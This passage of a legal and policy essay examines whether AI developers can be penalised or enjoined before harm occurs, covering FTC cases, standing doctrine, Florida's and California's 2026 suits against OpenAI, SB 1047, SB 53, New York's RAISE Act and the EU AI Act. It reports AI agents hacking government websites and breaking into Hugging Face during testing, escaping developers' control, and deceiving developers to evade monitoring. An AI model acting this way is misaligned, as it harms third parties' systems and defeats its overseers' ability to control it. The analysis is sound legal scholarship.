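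A signal does not prove that the drug caused the illness. The disease being treated may have caused it, and news coverage can prompt a rush of reports. The ratio can also rise without any more injuries. If the painkiller were gentler on the stomach and *b* fell from 950 to 450, the PRR for heart attacks would double to 3.3. When Evans and colleagues tried their rule on 15 new drugs in Britain, it produced 481 signals. About 70% were known reactions, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying illness, and 17% needed more investigation.

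A few reports are persuasive by themselves. If a symptom stops when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when the patient starts again, the drug probably caused it. This test does not work for the worst injuries, such as a fatal stroke, because they cannot stop and return.

### An FDA for AI

Some people want governments to license advanced AI as the FDA licenses drugs, with the developer proving safety before release. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, goes further than drug law. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, along with strong public support. The FDA can approve a drug while experts still disagree about it, and it decides after years of development, when the maker asks to sell the drug.

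The FDA already authorises AI products with a narrow medical purpose. In 2018 it authorised a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Abràmoff and colleagues had tested the system on 900 patients in ordinary clinics, where it detected the disease in 87% of those who had it and correctly ruled it out in 91% of those who didn't. The system had one task and a defined group of patients, and each result could be compared with a right answer.

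The blood-thinner chatbot could go through a similar process. Its indication, the use for which a regulator approves a product, would be advice to adults who already have a prescription. A trial would randomly assign patients to the chatbot or a leaflet and count dangerous doses of the drug, since serious bleeds would be too rare to measure in a trial of ordinary size. The chatbot's equivalent of a dose is harder to define, but it is probably how much the chatbot may do, from explaining a prescription to changing it, because the danger grows as fewer people check its advice.

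The trial would need real users. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and what to do. Working alone, the AI models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. The models are now old, but a regulator that tested only the model would have badly overestimated its value to patients. This is the best argument for borrowing the controlled trial from drug law, whether or not AI law also adopts drug licensing.

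Drug law fits a general-purpose model much less well, because the model has no indication, meaning a specific use for which it could be tested and approved. People use it to write code, draft contracts and ask about their medicines, and no trial could cover every use. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a user selling shoes from one stealing passwords, so much of the danger depends on circumstances that a test of the model would miss. They also oppose licences for powerful AI because these would concentrate the technology in a few companies, and a flaw in one company's model could then affect everyone who depends on it.

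American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions it was not approved to treat, and the law lets them judge when that is sensible. Nobody makes that judgment when a patient asks a general chatbot about blood thinners. A regulator could require a licence only for products sold for medical use, but a company might then avoid the requirement by saying that its chatbot does not give medical advice, even though it still does.

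The objection is weaker when the regulator has one specific danger in mind. It can ask whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon without having a list of approved uses. It would still have to decide how much risk to accept. The FDA's method of weighing risk against benefit for a stated use would help little with that decision, because a general model's benefits are spread over thousands of unrelated tasks.

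Updates are another difficulty, because AI developers revise their models constantly, while a drug maker must go back to the FDA before changing its formula. Congress has let the FDA approve planned changes to medical devices in advance, so a maker can update its software without filing a new application each time. After each update, the maker of the eye-disease system can rerun the same test on the same kinds of photographs, but the developer of a general model would first have to decide which of its thousands of uses to retest.

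## Consumer protection suits and injunctions against AI companies

No American agency licenses general-purpose chatbots as the FDA licenses drugs. An authority that wants to restrict one but has no AI statute to use must rely on general business laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and the states have similar laws. Florida and California used theirs to sue OpenAI in 2026.

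### How likely is "likely"?

Since 1994 the FTC has been able to call a practice unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The FTC can therefore rely on either actual or likely harm. Congress based the test on the FTC's 1980 policy statement, which says that a small harm to many people can count as substantial, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm.

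The main dispute over the word "likely" involved LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta. Its billing manager had installed LimeWire, a music-sharing program, on an office computer, which exposed a file containing the Social Security numbers and medical details of about 9,300 patients. In 2008 Tiversa, a security company, found the file, downloaded it and offered to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, Tiversa told the FTC about the leak, and the agency brought a case against LabMD in 2013.

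The FTC's administrative judge, Michael Chappell, dismissed the case in 2015. He took "likely" to mean probable. In seven years, nobody had found a patient harmed by the leak, and a former Tiversa employee testified that the company had faked evidence of the file spreading to other computers. Chappell concluded that the agency's lawyers had shown only that harm was possible.

The commissioners overruled him in 2016. They reasoned that a practice could be likely to cause injury even if the probability was low, provided the potential injury was large. The file had sat for about 11 months on a network with millions of users. The commissioners also argued that exposing someone's medical information is an injury in itself, whatever anyone does with it. This second argument requires no prediction, because it treats the harm as having already happened.

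LabMD appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which suspended the order in November 2016 during the appeal. The court doubted that an intangible harm of this kind was enough, and it refused to read "likely" to include "something that has a low likelihood". It threw out the order in 2018 on a different ground: the FTC had told LabMD to adopt a reasonable security programme without specifying what that involved, and the judges thought this was too vague for any court to enforce. They assumed without deciding that LabMD's conduct had been unfair, so they never settled what "likely" means.

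The court made the stronger argument about language. *Ethyl* allowed the EPA to weigh severity against probability, but that case concerned the word "endanger", while "likely" refers only to probability. But neither side properly addressed whether to count the risk to each patient separately or to all 9,300 together. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a victim of identity theft, harm to at least one patient would be almost certain, even though harm to any particular patient would be unlikely.

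Even if injury counted as likely, the developer of the blood-thinner chatbot could argue under the FTC's test that patients can avoid the danger by asking a pharmacist, and that the benefit of good advice to everyone else outweighs about ten bleeds a year. The first defence is weak if the chatbot's wrong answers sound as certain as its right ones. The second might succeed, and the FTC would need evidence about the benefits as well as the injuries to defeat it.

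### Rite Aid and Rytr

The FTC has applied the unfairness test to AI companies and their customers, but the evidence has varied widely. Its case against the drugstore chain Rite Aid, which it settled in December 2023, relied largely on harm that had already occurred. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to compare shoppers' faces with pictures of suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC's complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent people, including an 11-year-old girl whom they stopped and searched.

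Some of the FTC's evidence against Rite Aid did not depend on finding a victim. Over five days, the company's facial recognition system reported the same suspect more than 900 times in over 130 stores, in cities as distant as New York and Los Angeles, so most of those alerts had to be wrong. The FTC also faulted Rite Aid for failing to test the system's accuracy, a failure the agency could have discovered before anyone searched a child.

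In a settlement, Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for security for five years and to delete the images and any algorithms it had built from them. It denied the allegations, and the case never went to trial. The company had switched the system off more than three years before the settlement, so the order came too late to prevent the original failures.

The FTC acted on predicted harm in its case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. One of the tool's functions could turn a few words from a subscriber into a detailed customer review, full of specifics the subscriber had never supplied. The FTC alleged in 2024 that some subscribers had generated thousands of reviews and that the function had practically no honest use, but it did not identify any fake review that a subscriber had published. The commissioners voted three to two to approve a settlement that barred Rytr from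 selling a review-writing service.

The FTC set that order aside in December 2025. President Trump's AI plan had called for the agency to review orders that burdened innovation, and the commission concluded that the complaint had not met the legal test. Christopher Mufarrige, its head of consumer protection, objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". On this view, possible misuse by customers is not an injury, and a tool's maker is not responsible for that misuse without some further basis.

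Mufarrige was right that "potentially" falls short of "likely", but the original complaint alleged more than he implied. A subscriber who generates thousands of reviews has probably not tried thousands of products, so the volume was evidence of deception. The complaint was weaker on injury, because a fake review harms nobody until someone posts it and a shopper believes it. The FTC could have searched shopping sites for text that matched Rytr's output, but it treated the link between generated reviews and injury as obvious. The order lasted a year, during which the commission's majority changed but the statute did not.

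In October, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating two of the largest developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, for possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic warned of significant costs and possible changes to how it designs its models.

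The FTC needs little reason to open an investigation. The Supreme Court held in 1950 that the agency may demand information "merely on suspicion" that a company is breaking the law, or just to make sure that it is not. Bringing an unfairness case would be harder. The Rytr decision does not rule one out, because that case concerned customers who might misuse a tool, whereas some of the recent incidents involved a developer's own models acting against its instructions. But the injury must be to consumers. If a model breaks into another company's computers, the FTC would probably have to show that the break-in harmed, or was likely to harm, the people whose data were stored there.

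### Who may sue before an injury

A private person who sues in federal court must show standing, meaning a personal stake in the dispute. Federal judges derive this requirement from the Constitution, so Congress cannot waive it.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) is the leading case on future harm. Lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged a law that let the government monitor foreigners abroad. They thought the government would probably intercept their conversations with clients and sources, and some had begun to travel overseas to talk in person. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they lacked standing. The majority said that a future injury must be "certainly impending" and that a reasonable likelihood is not enough. It also held that the plaintiffs could not rely on their travel costs, because otherwise anyone could gain standing by spending money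 to avoid a harm they feared. In a footnote, the majority acknowledged that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead, and later rulings treat either as sufficient.

The Court applied the idea to a large group in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit agency, had compared only first and last names before marking people's files as possible matches with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A car dealer saw the alert on Sergio Ramirez and refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same alert, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million.

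All of them claimed that TransUnion had been careless about accuracy. The Supreme Court, again by five to four, held that only 1,853 had standing for that claim, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses during the seven months the case covered. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent it to anyone in that period. The majority compared them to a person insulted in a letter that the writer keeps in a desk drawer.

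The majority also treated injunctions and damages differently. A person who faces a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of harm may seek an injunction to prevent it. A risk that never materialized is not enough for damages, although distress caused by knowing of the risk might be. This distinction makes sense, because an injunction is useful only before the harm happens, when there is nothing yet to compensate. The Court's view that the risk was speculative is less convincing, since TransUnion had sent out the reports of 23% of the group in seven months and selling credit reports was its business. Justice Elena Kagan asked in dissent why anyone would call further sales speculative.

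A patient who plans to consult the blood-thinner chatbot next week, and faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of injury, clearly fails these tests. A patients' association would also fail. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Court held that environmental groups could not sue based on the statistical probability that some of their many members would be harmed. So none of the people the chatbot would injure could sue in federal court beforehand.

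Plaintiffs have a stronger case when they can describe a specific danger to themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access by Mentally Ill* (2026) covers a woman's request for an emergency order against OpenAI. She says her former boyfriend, suffering from delusions that ChatGPT had encouraged, stalked her for months and used the chatbot to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. She asked the court to make OpenAI cut off his access, stop him from opening new accounts and warn her if he tried. The past harassment is evidence of what may follow, and the order would affect one user out of hundreds of millions.

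State attorneys general can avoid the standing rules by enforcing state law in state courts, where the federal constitutional limit does not apply. Since 2004, California's unfair competition law has required private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, but it does not require this of the attorney general.

### Interim orders

A full trial can take years, so plaintiffs often ask for a preliminary injunction, which restrains the defendant until the court decides the case. The federal test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The plaintiff must show four things:

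- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardships favours it;
- the order would serve the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar training off California because the noise could injure whales. The lower courts had held that a strong case and a "possibility" of irreparable harm were enough for an injunction. The Supreme Court required that the harm be likely. The Navy said it had trained there for 40 years without a documented injury to a marine mammal, and the groups replied that injured whales mostly go unseen. The justices did not resolve that dispute, because they found that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed any such harm.

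Governments often face an easier test. When the FTC seeks a preliminary injunction, the judge must by statute weigh the equities and the agency's chance of winning, and the statute does not mention irreparable harm. California's Supreme Court held in 1983 that once a public body shows it will probably win under a law that provides for injunctions, judges should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. The reasoning is that legislators have already judged the conduct harmful by banning it, which is more persuasive for a specific ban than for a general law against unfairness.

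### Florida's request to halt development

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, including unfair practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. It alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides, weakened users' critical thinking and made children dependent on it. It describes the injuries as past, present and future, and alleges that irreparable injury will continue unless a judge intervenes.

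These are mostly claims of actual harm, and OpenAI has contested similar claims elsewhere. Three private suits in federal court concern the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime and that ChatGPT is not a product. If ChatGPT is not a product, Florida's defective-design claim also fails, even if the state can prove injuries.

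That defence is weaker against the deception claims. According to the complaint, a statement is deceptive under Florida law if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. The state can therefore challenge OpenAI's safety assurances without linking ChatGPT to a particular death. But the natural remedy is an order to stop giving those assurances, and a company could comply by admitting the danger and changing nothing else.

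On 28 September the state went much further, asking a judge for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that the motion cited attempts by OpenAI's agents to hack US government websites. It also cited a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by AI models. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state also asked the judge to bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT, restrict the collection of children's data, and curb the chatbot's human-like manner and its tendency to prolong conversations.

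The requests about minors fit the harm alleged in the original complaint, but the halt to development fits it poorly, because stopping work on the next model would not protect a teenager who is talking to the present one. Florida also did not expressly ask for such a halt in its June complaint. It sought to end the alleged practices "in the State of Florida", while OpenAI is based in San Francisco. Courts normally use interim orders to preserve the kind of relief a plaintiff could win at trial, so OpenAI could object that the state is seeking broader relief now than it requested as a final remedy. Florida's best answer is that it had already accused OpenAI in the complaint of designing a dangerous product without adequate safety testing, and had asked for an end to every practice described there.

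The case for the halt must therefore rest mainly on the incidents with AI agents. These make further incidents almost certain, but an injunction requires likely irreparable harm, and Walker and Lotz note that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused any real-world harm. The number of incidents alone can't show that such harm is likely. Tens of thousands of incidents would include at least a couple of disasters if one in 10,000 did grave damage, but almost certainly none if the rate were one in a billion. The state needs evidence of how severe the incidents could have been, and the developers hold that evidence.

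The motion tries to fill the gap with OpenAI's own statements. It calls the request a rare one that the defendants "have publicly endorsed", since Altman had spoken in favour of slowing down. The complaint also cites his warnings that AI could lead to human extinction. These remarks are useful evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, but they do not show that harm is likely while a temporary order is in force. Supporting rules for every company also does not amount to accepting an order against one, a point OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, made when he said the company wanted policies for the whole industry.

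OpenAI had also announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The pause weakens the claim that harm is likely without a court order, but it is voluntary, and OpenAI could end it at any time.

The biggest problem with Florida's request may be its wording. According to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), the state wants "third-party approved safety guardrails". Someone would have to decide who the third party is and what it should approve. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the LabMD order for similar vagueness, and Florida's own rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. The condition would also shift the burden of proof. After the state showed likely harm once, OpenAI could not build a model until it had satisfied an outside reviewer, as a drug maker must satisfy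 the FDA. A county judge would have to improvise the procedures and appeals that a legislature could write into such a system.

The main ruling so far decided only which court should hear the case. OpenAI had tried to have it heard in federal court, but *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned it in September, at least two weeks before the injunction motion. The attorney general had prepared for this by disclaiming any federal claim in the complaint. In state court, a Florida judge will apply Florida's test for injunctions, which is similar to the one in *Winter*, and will not have to decide whether the state has standing under *Clapper*.

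### California's suit

California filed its case on 16 November 2026, about four months after OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes narrower allegations than Florida's and ties them more closely to how OpenAI tests its models. It says the break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a poorly supervised environment with known kinds of weakness. It also cites similar attacks on other organisations and argues that the next loss of control could put almost anything connected to the internet at risk.

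One of the state's two main theories is that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A court could find the company's assurances deceptive even if none of the undisclosed incidents injured anyone.

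The second theory is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares, such as blocking a road or fouling a river. Judges can order the defendant to abate, or remove, a nuisance. The best precedent for California is a 2017 appeals court decision about lead paint. Manufacturers had promoted the paint for use inside homes decades earlier, and the court upheld an order that they pay to make older houses safe. Its reasoning is close to a likely-harm standard, because it explained that abatement exists to remove a hazard before it does further harm, not to compensate anyone for past harm.

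Other courts have refused to extend nuisance law that far. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because it did not want judges to use nuisance law to regulate products. In one respect California's theory is stronger than the lead paint and opioid claims, because the paint and pills did their damage after the companies had sold them, while OpenAI still controlled the tests, or should have. But an inspector can find lead paint on a wall, whereas California has to show that the danger from OpenAI's testing persists after the company changed its safeguards.

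The state wants orders to end the practices and abate the nuisance, along with restitution, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a judge counted only the 80 incidents, the penalties would total about $400,000, which is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But judges can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The total was so high because the company had distributed its misleading material so many times. Under a similar approach, the penalties for OpenAI's public statements would be far larger than those for the break-ins.

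Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes Pusateri's reply for OpenAI. He said that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, had strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with the attorney general. He also complained that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. That is a poor legal defence, since a company cannot excuse its own conduct by pointing to its competitors. It is a better argument for a rule that covers every laboratory, because a court can give orders only to the parties in a lawsuit.

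## AI statutes: the dispute over pre-harm enforcement and the laws in force

A statute can bind every large AI developer at once, but legislators must decide in advance what developers have to do and what the state must prove to punish a failure. In California, the debate was mostly about pre-harm enforcement, which means penalties or orders imposed for breaking a safety duty before the breach has injured anyone. California and New York have so far allowed very little. The European Union has allowed more, though some of its rules do not apply yet.

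### SB 1047 and fines without an injury

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage. The bill required each developer to write a safety and security protocol, with tests good enough to give "reasonable assurance" that its model would not cause a catastrophe. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance that developers had to consider.

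If a developer violated the requirements, the attorney general could sue it for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeated violation. This applied even if the model had hurt no one. Health inspectors fine restaurants on the same principle, whether or not a customer has fallen ill.

Anthropic (2024) made the best-known objection to pre-harm enforcement in a letter of 23 July to a California Assembly committee. It accepted that catastrophic risks were real and that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage them. But it argued that such enforcement suits mature industries with known best practices, while AI safety practices were still "the subject of original scientific research". Anthropic said its leaders had spent months drafting its own safety policy, the first in the industry, yet applying the policy to a single product launch had exposed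 many ambiguities. It argued that a new agency that had never built an AI model could easily require the wrong precautions.

The company proposed to rely mainly on deterrence. Developers would have to publish a safety plan but could choose its contents. The state could act before any harm only if a developer failed to publish or carry out its plan, made false statements about it, or created an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The developer might then have to pay even if a terrorist had misused its model.

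Critics replied that some catastrophes would cost far more than any company could pay. Suppose a developer has $10 billion, and each year its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $400 billion in damage. The expected damage is $400 million a year, but the developer expects to pay at most $10 million, because it can't lose more than it has. Liability therefore gives it reason to spend only up to $10 million a year on prevention, when up to $400 million would be worth spending. This makes an actual-harm standard weakest against the kind of disaster SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

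Anthropic's exception for imminent risks only partly addresses this, because someone outside the company has to notice the risk in time. The letter also suggested that sceptics of catastrophic risk could decline to guard against it "at their own peril", but other people would bear most of that risk.

The argument that safety practices were too immature to require by law was better, though it applied to some precautions more than others. In 2024 nobody knew how to test reliably whether a model would deceive its developer, but security engineers had known for decades how to isolate a dangerous program from the internet. A law could have required competent isolation without requiring tests for deception.

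### The August amendments and the veto

Wiener amended the bill in August 2024. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill. The state could now seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual test in negligence cases. They also removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill and gave its main duties to an existing agency.

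The attorney general could still ask a judge for an injunction before any harm occurred. The bill no longer listed shutting down or deleting a model as remedies, and Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. But the bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a judge could have blocked a release based on predicted harm.

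Under the amended bill, therefore, the state had to show harm or something close to it to collect a fine, but only a sufficient danger to get an order. The Supreme Court distinguished damages from injunctions in much the same way in *TransUnion*. The parallel is imperfect because damages compensate a victim, while a fine is supposed to make companies careful beforehand. If two companies skipped the same test, they would have been equally careless, but the state might have been able to fine only the one whose deployment happened to lead to harm or something close to it.

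Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom in a second letter on 21 August that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. It still considered the power to seek injunctions before harm occurred "a vector for overreach". It also predicted that more prescriptive rules could make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years, the first two of which ended in August 2026.

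Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it imposed stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was deployed in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener in his veto message that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he did not defend an actual-harm standard.

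His objection makes sense for a recipe chatbot, which is no more dangerous when it runs on a huge model, but much less sense for models that can act by themselves. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a law based only on where customers use a model would not have covered that danger.

### SB 53: penalties for broken promises

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend a new approach (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on their report. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

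The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The act sets no minimum probability for the risk.

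The blood-thinner chatbot falls outside this definition because it would injure people one at a time. Even a faulty update that gave thousands of users a wrong dose on the same day would not count, because bad medical advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct the definition lists.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or violates its own framework.

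This is pre-harm enforcement because the state does not need to show an injury, but the state is mostly enforcing commitments the company wrote itself. A developer that commits to weak precautions and follows them has complied. It may also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 is close to the plan Anthropic proposed in July 2024 but lacks two important parts. The act does not direct courts, after a catastrophe, to judge a company's care by the quality of its framework, and it gives the state no special power over imminent catastrophic risks. It contains no procedure for blocking a release. California's general business law allows injunctions against unlawful practices, so the attorney general might persuade a judge to order a company to obey its framework. Such an order would not help if the framework were too weak.

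*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma": legislators may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to harm if they wait. The act is supposed to produce evidence for better laws later by making companies disclose what they know and letting officials check it.

How much evidence it produces depends on what companies must report. The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

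- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

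Only the last of these covers a near miss, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception. If a developer's agents broke into another company's computers during a test and hurt nobody, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. The state could answer that the agents had evaded monitoring and that the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. It would also have to prove that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

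Makers of household goods have a stricter reporting duty than AI developers, since they must report even a possible hazard within 24 hours. An AI developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, though it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The act does provide some earlier warning. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Employees who assess or manage such risks may report a "specific and substantial danger" to the attorney general without retaliation, even if the company has broken no rule. But SB 53 did not require outside audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that enforcement would have to rely on media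 reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### New York drops its ban on risky releases

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have restricted deployment based on likely harm. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Before release, a developer had to test for such a risk and describe its methods. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the attorney general could have challenged that judgment before anyone was hurt.

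The rewritten law no longer includes the restriction on deployment or a requirement for annual independent audits, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

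The ban's "unreasonable risk" standard was a legitimate concern. The Consumer Product Safety Commission lost its case over foam insulation under that standard, and New York would have had to defend a risk estimate for an event that has never happened. But legislators could have written a narrower ban, for example on releasing a model that had failed the developer's own test for whether it helps with biological weapons. Instead, they left the state with no power to stop a release on the ground that it is dangerous.

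The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies most of SB 53, including its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, but sets a stricter reporting deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and may add reporting requirements without new legislation.

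New York also prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the office's costs. On its face, this restricts deployment more directly than anything in SB 53, and it requires no evidence of harm or danger. But the statement covers only such matters as the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the costs.

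### California reconsiders

Most of California's lawmaking in 2026 supplemented SB 53 without amending it. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, feared a separate Californian standard. The laws establish who may check a company's work but do not settle whether large developers must allow such checks.

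Another new law, SB 1119, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets a child "who suffers an actual harm" from a violation sue for compensation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Auditors can object to a dangerous design before it harms a child, but the family can sue under the law only after the harm occurs.

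The incidents with AI agents then changed the governor's position. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that on 18 September he ordered officials to recommend amendments to the state's AI safety laws, some of which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) asked whether independent verifiers should work inside the laboratories and check companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and whether frontier models should have a "kill switch". It also asked for a definition of critical safety incident that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", specifically the recent ones, which suggests that officials doubted the existing definition covered them.

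These changes were still proposals on 1 December. Wolffe (2026) reports in *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that Newsom planned an order to let agencies prepare for bills that lawmakers had drafted but not passed. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised independent verification and full incident reporting. A wider reporting duty would probably do more good than higher fines, because the attorney general cannot punish a breach that nobody reports to him.

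### The European Union: bans and incident reports

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It has several triggers, which apply to different products and took effect on different dates, starting with the Article 5 bans in February 2025.

Two of these bans depend on harm. One covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is "reasonably likely to cause" significant harm. A companion app that pleads with lonely users not to log off might qualify. An authority would have to show that the pleading changes what users do and is reasonably likely to cause them significant harm, but not that anyone has already been harmed.

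The phrase resembles the American test for unfair practices, and it is just as vague about how probable the harm must be. A European court could easily face the same dispute that arose over LabMD's leaked file, about whether "likely" means probable. Most of the other bans avoid the problem. For instance, employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and no authority has to show that the practice hurts anyone, because legislators made that judgment when they wrote the ban.

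The act's definition of a serious incident, by contrast, mostly describes harm that has already occurred, and it excludes near misses. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

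The act is more flexible about causation. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident once it has established a "reasonable likelihood" that the system caused it, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. If the blood-thinner chatbot counted as high-risk, its developer would almost certainly have to report the hospitalized man's bleed, since his doctors put the chance that the chatbot caused it at 40%. The same evidence would be too weak to prove in court that the chatbot injured him, but a report only starts an inquiry.

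"High-risk" is a legal category for AI used in areas such as hiring, policing and medical devices. In a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, legislators postponed the main duties for these systems to 2027 and 2028, so the reporting duty will probably have little effect until then.

### Systems that present a risk

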